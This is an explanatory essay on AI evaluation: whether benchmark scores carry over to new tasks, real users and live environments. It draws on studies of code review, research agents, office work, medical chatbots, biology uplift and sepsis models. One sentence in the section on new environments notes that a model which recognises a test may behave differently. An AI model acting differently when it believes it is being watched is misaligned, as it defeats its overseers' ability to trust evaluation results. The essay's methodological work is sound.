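Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method that predicts a given model's success on individual questions. They first rate each question's demands on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a person would need to answer it. They separately record the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

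Written rubrics describe each level and give three examples. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

To estimate the model's abilities, the researchers then have it answer all the questions and plot its success rate at each level of demand on each scale. For each scale, they leave out any question that makes a higher demand on another scale, since the model might fail it for an unrelated reason. They fit an S-shaped curve to each plot, and the model's ability on that scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success.

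For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an estimated ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Repeating the hardest questions hundreds of times would have lowered its average below 40%, but the estimated ability would have stayed at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same. The model's 18 abilities form its ability profile.

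Comparing this profile with the demands of a new question can suggest whether the model will succeed. A model with an ability of 4 in logic and 2 in medical knowledge should usually fail a question that demands level 1 in logic and level 4 in medicine, for lack of medical knowledge. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible method, training a separate statistical predictor for each model on the demand ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers.

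### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested the predictors on 15 models in three situations. In the easiest, the predictor had been trained on other questions from the same tasks. In the other two, they withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from its training. They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

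| Questions to predict | Predictor using demand ratings | Language model trained on the question text | Predictor using word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings predicted success no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

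These averages give more weight to the more accurate models and hide a difference between models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Current leading models reason more like o1 than GPT-4o, so the larger drop may be the better guide to them.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the method for general readers, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The 2025 preprint gives the same number as GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and AUROC isn't the share of correct predictions. An accuracy figure would also need a baseline for comparison. For example, o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would be right 84% of the time.

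The scales also cover only text, and none of the 18 directly covers, for example, keeping to a plan over several days. The battery includes few questions at the highest level and few that require a model to interact with anything. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop on new benchmarks to such gaps in the battery and expect more varied questions to reduce it, but they haven't shown that this would work for agents.

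A capability fails to transfer when a model fails at a task that demands no more than tasks it already does, under the same standard of success. A score can also drop because the new task is harder, or because the standard is stricter even though the task is the same. Demand ratings help explain why scores differ. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second demands much more. Tests against fuller versions of real work often change both the task and the standard.

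### Code that passes tests but not review

In a real project, a fix that passes SWE-bench Verified's automated tests would still need a maintainer's approval. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and colleagues measured how much this requirement changes models' results. They asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

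Maintainers don't always agree, so the researchers included 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the automated tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' standard, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

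The bugs and fixes were the same under both standards, so this gap isn't a failure to transfer to new tasks. Some of it comes from the maintainers' stricter standard, since they rejected many fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others for not solving the problem or for breaking other code. The automated tests had wrongly passed these fixes, which is a flaw in the original measurement.

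Automated tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found in its audits. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on a small sample of failed fixes covering 27 bugs and found a valid fix for only one bug. Correcting for this hardly changed the results.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, and better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems. The models are also old now. A newer benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, uses the stricter standard. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes the benchmark as 132 tasks in real projects, graded on whether a maintainer would merge the result.

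Whether the maintainers' standard is the right one depends on how the code will be used. A software company has to maintain its code for years, so it has good reason to care about style. An attacker needs an exploit to work only once, so an evaluator of dangerous capabilities shouldn't lower an exploit's score for messy code.

### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

In many benchmarks of AI research, agents try to improve a number, such as the speed of a training program. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much broader tasks, drawn from the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables has changed from the data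 a model usually receives. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of the two questions for six days, with $3,000 of model credit and further credit for running experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results like conference submissions. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the scaffold. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. So the engineering skill that benchmarks measure did carry over to a long, open-ended project.

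The agents were bad at deciding what to study and when the evidence was good enough. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on data they had made up or picked by hand. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. Both asked AI reviewers for criticism and received many of the same objections the human experts later raised, but mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers.

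This is better described as a broader task than as a failure of engineering skill to transfer, because the benchmarks had never required that kind of judgment. The result leaves doubt about whether the agents have that judgment at all. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent, so a better scaffold might have improved their performance. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, they saw nearly all the same failures. This makes a fault in one scaffold a less likely explanation, though two research questions are a very small sample.

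Success is also hard to define. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. NeurIPS reviews are inconsistent even for human work. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The study had no equivalent of METR's human baseline, in which reviewers graded human and AI work without knowing which was which. But the scores were very low and the experts gave specific reasons for them, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections.

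### Office work spread over thousands of files

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a benchmark of office work. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks in four projects, each representing several weeks of work in a field such as data science or corporate strategy. The agents must produce work such as financial models and board presentations. The information they need is scattered over nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other.

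Each task has a list of criteria that the work either meets or doesn't. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

The 3% is low partly because a task counts only if the agent meets every criterion. If a task had 20 criteria and an agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only 12% of the time. A manager might still find most of that work useful, or one wrong figure might make the whole presentation unusable. Because the share of criteria met and the share of perfect tasks measure different things, an evaluator who compares AA-Briefcase with an older benchmark has to use the same kind of score for both.

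The tasks also require more searching than most benchmarks do. The stronger models passed about 55% of the criteria that required only the instructions and about 40% of those that required five or more files. The number of files might not cause the whole difference, because criteria that require more files may be harder in other ways too. These models also failed almost half of the criteria that required no files, so searching can't be their only problem.

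Artificial Analysis didn't report how well people do on the same tasks, so the 3% doesn't show whether the models fall short of professionals or the criteria are too demanding for anyone. A consultant with the same files and no chance to ask a colleague might also miss some criteria.

By early December 2026, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, led the updated version of the benchmark with an Elo rating of 1,811, compared with 1,653 for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. Elo ratings compare models with each other, as chess ratings compare players. The gap shows that Sonnet 5.5 is better at this work, but ratings can keep rising while even the best model rarely completes a task perfectly.

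### What a matched comparison requires

Suppose the airline's agent completes 80% of booking changes, according to an automated check of the database. It then completes only 40% of baggage claims, according to a supervisor. The airline can't tell how much of the 40-point drop comes from the new task and how much from the new judge. It could find out by applying both standards to both tasks:

| Task | Automated check | Supervisor's review |
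|---|---|---|
| Booking changes | 80% | 50% |
| Baggage claims | 70% | 40% |

With these invented results, the supervisor's standard accounts for 30 points of the drop and the change of task for 10. The airline would still need to know whether baggage claims are harder in general. It could have experienced staff do both tasks with the same information and tools. If their success on the automated check fell from 95% to 85%, the claims would be harder for people too. If they scored 95% on both tasks, the agent would have a difficulty with claims that people don't share.

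Human results aren't enough, because a task that is easy for people can be hard for a model. The airline could also rate the demands of both tasks and use the agent's past results to predict its success on claims. If the airline predicted 80% and the agent achieved 70%, the 10-point gap could be a failure to transfer, or the claims could make a demand that the ratings left out. Testing other models might help separate these explanations. But if every model did worse than predicted, they might all share a weakness, so the airline couldn't conclude that the claims were harder in general.

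Everything except the task has to stay the same, including the model version, scaffold, token budget and chance to revise. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after the company upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits. Comparing a score on one task from before the upgrade with a score on another task from after it would mix the effect of the upgrade with the effect of the task. The number of attempts also has to match, since some benchmarks, such as a data-analysis test from Artificial Analysis, require five successes in five attempts.

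The airline also needs enough tasks. With 100 tasks of each type, the 10-point difference on the automated check would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 570 tasks of each type.

METR's study comes closest to this design because it applied two standards to the same work and measured how well people did under the stricter one. For a matched comparison with the research agents, evaluators would give human researchers the same questions and six days, then have experts grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them. For AA-Briefcase, professionals could do a sample of the tasks under the agents' conditions. The evaluators could also rerun the agents with only the files each task requires, to measure how much of the difficulty comes from finding the right information.

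## Whether a capability carries over to new users

The same model can produce very different results with different users, because the user has to supply the right information, recognize a good answer and act on it. An airline may find that its agent settles baggage claims well when staff enter each claim in full. When customers write their own claims, some will forget the flight number or describe the bag badly, and others will misread a correct answer.

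A benchmark tests only the model alone, so two comparisons help to measure how users affect the results. The difference between the model alone and people working with it shows how much of the capability is lost in use. The difference between people with the model and people without it is the uplift. Suppose a model alone completes 90% of tasks, people using it complete 60%, and people without it complete 40%. The loss is 30 percentage points, but the uplift is still 20.

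The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns participants to work with or without the model. The groups then differ only by chance and in whether they have access to the model.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant had the symptoms. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led them to choose it. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any condition on that list counted as a success.

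The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted health website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the uplift in naming conditions was negative, since the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant one. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, that ratio implies that about 47%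 of the control group did.

The conversations show where the information went missing:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came before the model gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

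The rest of the loss came afterwards, when participants failed at least about half the time to give a relevant condition even though the model had named one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than at random. Medical training may not solve this, since Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

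Having a second language model play the patient would be much cheaper, and the τ-Bench airline test already simulates its customers this way. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choice of action in one scenario than in another, real participants scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. Scores for naming conditions showed no relationship between the two groups. Ten scenarios are too few to measure these relationships precisely, but an airline should still be wary of a score that depends on a simulated customer.

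Scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how users would perform. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The participants weren't ill, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms more fully or less clearly. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would too. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might recover some of the early loss. To recover the rest, it would also have to make clear which of its suggestions mattered.

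### Stating what a benchmark assumes about people

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) attributes such gaps to assumptions about users that benchmark designers leave unstated. Some of these, which the paper calls task assumptions, concern the conversation, such as who writes the questions and whether the user can reply. Evaluators can test them by comparing the benchmark with real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens outside the conversation, such as whether the user follows the advice, and testing them requires observing people.

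They treat the gap between benchmark and deployment as a sum, with one term for each assumption that fails. For the medical trial, they changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Success rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the question, model answers once | 95% | |
| Patients write the question, model answers once | 83% | 12 points |
| Patient and model hold a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
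| Patient gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

On these figures, a more realistic benchmark could have revealed about half the gap in advance. It wouldn't have helped any patients, but its score of 64% would have misled fewer people than 95%. The other half depends on what people do with the answers. This split is approximate. Taking the steps in another order could change the 12 and the 19, though not their sum, and the 30 is whatever remains. Using Bean and colleagues' count of how often the models mentioned a relevant condition would raise the 64% to about 69%.

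Raman and colleagues propose that designers publish a BenchmarkCard with each benchmark. The card lists who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, whether the model answers once or holds a conversation, whether its output counts as the final decision, and which outcome the benchmark measures. Anyone considering a deployment then notes beside each entry whether it also holds in that setting. The card for the medical benchmark would list that experienced doctors wrote the questions and that the model's answer was final. Someone considering a chatbot for patients at home would note that the patients write the questions and that the model's answer isn't final.

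The entry on outcomes matters because evaluators can substitute a convenient measure for the one people care about. Raman and colleagues describe a study of health workers who test patients for diseases such as malaria. The workers thought notes written with a model's help were better, but the model didn't improve their choice of which patients to test.

*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) suggests leaving trials until last because they are expensive. Evaluators would first compare the card with the deployment, collect real conversations, and measure how far performance falls on them. If it falls far, the developer should improve the model before anyone pays for a trial. Domain experts would then choose which assumptions about behaviour most need a trial. This order seems sensible, but Raman and colleagues worked through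 their example after the trial's results were known. The card also won't help evaluators spot an assumption that its questions don't cover.

### Novices in a laboratory

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities worry that a model's knowledge will reach users who could do harm with it. Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement that a written answer may not convey.

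Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help people with almost no laboratory experience. Their 153 participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77, chosen at random, had the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

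The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the work proved much harder than expected. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

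Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to AI multiplies novices' success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with AI, but the true figure might be anywhere from 15% to 52%. AI access might therefore lower novices' success rate or more than double it.

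Judging by the upper end, a fivefold or tenfold improvement is still unlikely for these people, tasks and models. That doesn't cover more skilled users, or users with software built to guide the work. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case, which matters to anyone deciding what precautions to take against biological risk.

The group with AI had a clearer advantage in partial progress. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though not always by much. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish with more time, but the trial couldn't test that.

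Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and these results. Novices may not know enough to notice a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. They may also not have used the models as well as they could have, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Some of the evidence fits the first explanation better. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers, and participants with access to them requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Heavier use of the models also didn't predict success on the one task where the researchers could check.

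A computer-based trial avoids the problem of manual skill but supports a narrower claim. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 biology novices for written, multiple-choice and programming tasks. Some already had experience evaluating or prompting language models, a skill that also matters, so they were novices only in biology.

### Experienced software developers

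Experts are better able to spot a bad answer, but they also need less help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR with 16 developers on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

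Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

An earlier trial at Google had the opposite result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated that three AI features made 96 of the company's engineers about 21% faster on one complex task, though the confidence interval was wide. The two trials differed in the tools, the tasks and how well people knew the code, and the results alone can't show which of these differences mattered. Paradis and colleagues caution that their estimate may not hold for other tools or later dates.

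METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks now took the original developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join, which METR attributes partly to lower pay, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI would halve, the measured saving will be only 14%. For this reason, METR thinks the real benefit was probably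 larger than its estimates, but it can't say by how much.

Surveys are easier to run than trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who builds a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week has saved a lot of time on something that may not matter much.

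The developers Becker and colleagues studied misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, so even the lower figures warrant caution. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

Much larger claims come from inside AI companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR, which examined the company's data, treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff had put little effort into answering informal polls, and a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as faster progress for the whole company. METR estimated that the company's overall progress on well-defined tasks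 was about twice as fast as before, and it attributed most of the increase to AI.

### Designing a trial

If the airline wants to know whether its agent helps customers settle baggage claims, it could draw on RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of both uplift studies and benchmarks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for trials only.

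Under the guidelines, researchers should define the population by its knowledge of the subject and experience with AI, and measure both before assigning anyone to a group. The airline needs customers who have never used a chatbot as well as those who use one daily. Its staff would be easier to recruit but know too much about baggage rules. Bean and colleagues matched their groups to the UK population. In Hong and colleagues' study, 81% of participants were undergraduates, who may learn laboratory work faster than other novices.

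How much training participants should get depends on the claim being tested. Experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, noted that participants often use AI less than researchers expect. Most of the experts thought that a test of a model's maximum contribution should include training or recruit experienced users. The airline wants to know about ordinary customers, so training them would inflate its result. If a trial includes training, both groups should get it, as they did in Hong and colleagues' study. Otherwise the training might explain the difference between the groups.

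The comparison group should have whatever people would use without the model. For the airline, that is the existing claim form and telephone line. The two groups' screens should look alike apart from the AI, so that the effect of a better layout isn't mistaken for the effect of the model.

Researchers also have to watch for people in the comparison group who use AI anyway. If the agent raises success from 40% to 60%, but a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses an equally good AI tool, that group's success rate will be 44% and the measured uplift will fall from 20 points to 16. To prevent this, Hong and colleagues blocked AI services on the network and on participants' devices. The guidelines recommend comparing participants by assigned group and reporting separately on those who actually used the tool.

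A trial can support a claim about one model only if participants use the same version throughout. Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in the last weeks of the trial. Their result is therefore about access to the best models available that summer, and it can't be attributed to any single model.

The number of participants depends mostly on how common success is and how large an effect the researchers want to detect. A standard approximation for each group is:

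n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and z₂ on the chance of detecting a real effect. For a one-sided test at the usual 5% level and a 90% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 1.28. The rates that Hong and colleagues had planned for give about 72 people per group, close to the number they recruited. To detect a doubling from the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, they would have needed about 350 per group.

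The guidelines set a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, because early studies set precedents and false positives are harmful. With a two-sided test at that level, detecting the same doubling would take about 680 people per group. Testing whether AI helps some users more than others takes roughly four times as many people as detecting an average effect. Few evaluators could afford laboratory studies that large, so a pilot study to estimate the success rate is worth its cost.

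Under the guidelines, researchers should also choose the main outcome in advance and have the work marked by people who don't know who had AI. The guidelines include a template for the final claim, which should state the population, task, type of access, effect, comparison and period. For the medical trial, the claim might be that among UK adults judging written scenarios in late 2024, access to one of three chatbots cut the odds of naming a relevant condition by 31% to 53%, compared with their usual sources. Any claim about sick people or later models would need more evidence. Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines leads to better studies.

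### Whether trials are out of date when they appear

Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. For Hong and colleagues, the gap was about six months. An AI developer could fairly object that many people had stopped using the models in both trials by the time the results were published. According to the guidelines for trials, recording the model version doesn't solve this problem.

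How much the delay matters depends partly on the result. If a trial found that an old model gave novices a large and dangerous advantage, a stronger model without better safeguards would probably give them one too. A finding of little or no uplift goes out of date much sooner, because the next model may help them. The same is true of useful capabilities, so the medical trial is poor evidence that today's chatbots don't help patients.

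Trials can also reveal why people fail, and those reasons may hold for longer than the success rates. Patients, for example, will probably keep leaving out symptoms they think are unimportant, whichever model they use. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for studying how uplift works as well as how large it is, and for using large trials to develop benchmarks that evaluators can run quickly on new models. Before relying on such a benchmark, evaluators would need to check that it predicts the results of the original trial. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients failed that check. A benchmark that passed would still need periodic rechecking, because users get better at working with AI.

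Repeating the same trial with newer models would give the clearest comparison, but METR's follow-up shows how hard that can become. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or fixed tasks, which would prevent developers from holding any back but would resemble their normal work less closely. METR could also assign each developer to work with or without AI for the whole trial, but developers who refuse to give up AI would then be even less likely to take part.

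## Whether a capability carries over to new environments

An airline's AI agent can perform differently in a test than in live service, even when the same customers make the same requests, because the test runs on an incomplete copy of the booking system.

A test is too easy if it leaves out obstacles the agent would meet in live service, for instance if the test copy of an airline's booking system never goes offline or locks a booking for a fraud check. It is too hard if it leaves out help, for instance if the live agent could pass a difficult case to a supervisor and the tested one couldn't. Tidier data usually raises the score, but tidying can also remove something useful, such as a note from the customer's last call. In a test, an agent loses nothing by trying refund after refund until one goes through, which would alert the fraud team in live service. But a test may also count a request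 for approval as a failure when the airline would prefer the agent to ask. Invented names or oddly neat instructions may reveal that it is a test, and a model that notices may behave differently.

These effects can partly cancel. Suppose an agent scores 80% in the test. If outages in live service lower its score by 15 points and a supervisor's help raises it by 10, it will score 75%. An evaluator who considered only the outages would predict 65%.

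### A sepsis model outside its developer's data

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

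Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63, substantially worse than the figure Epic had reported. Guessing would score 0.5. Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes advice on medical safety, gives the model's sensitivity in the study as 33% and its specificity as 83%, so it missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases. At those rates, in 1,000 hospitalizations the model would flag 23 of the 70 with sepsis and 158 of the 930 without, so about one alert in eight would be right.

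In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. Part of the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy therefore comes from a different standard of success, and not only from the change of hospital. A different standard also explained part of the gap when maintainers reviewed code that had passed automated tests.

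The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a model can score well on these patients without telling the doctor anything new. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) advises hospitals to check whether the conditions behind a model's performance still hold when they most need the model, which for sepsis is before anyone has acted on a suspicion.

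Michigan was only one of the places where the sepsis model was tested. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Evaluators could not have predicted the other hospitals' results from any one hospital's.

### The updated model at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use over 227,091 hospital visits. To compare sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases there.

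| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged visits that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its results were close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The model's ability to rank patients by risk carried over fairly well, but a given score did not mean the same thing at every site. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many patients whom a threshold of 14 would catch.

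Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. If that explains the performance gap, the gap is partly due to the mix of cases, which reweighting could correct for. But the Michigan patients also stayed longer and had more complex illnesses, and four sites are too few to separate these causes.

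On Epic's advice, the researchers also calculated the areas under the curve without patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a model that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the cases the hospital has to treat.

### Modest scores and real benefits

The original model did well in a randomized trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland in 2019, when the Michigan patients were also in hospital. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes the trial's 598 emergency patients. Staff saw the model's alerts for 285 patients, while the system recorded the alerts for the other 313 without showing them. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the other group, and spent a median of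 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

The same model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at one hospital and helped patients at another. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial at the second hospital, told Contagion that the Michigan researchers measured how well the model predicts sepsis, while he measured how well doctors do when they have the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports a trial with the same figures and adds that an automated message also went to a pharmacist. The benefit therefore came from the alert and the pharmacist together, and a hospital that installed only the alert might not get it.

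Alerts don't always help. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a randomized roll-out of septic-shock alerts in which the main treatment outcome was 39.0% in one group and 38.9% in the other. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result for COMPOSER, another sepsis model, at two emergency departments. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* gives the associated fall in hospital sepsis deaths as 17%. The COMPOSER study compared patients before and after the hospitals introduced the model, so other changes in care between 2021 and 2023 could explain some of the fall.

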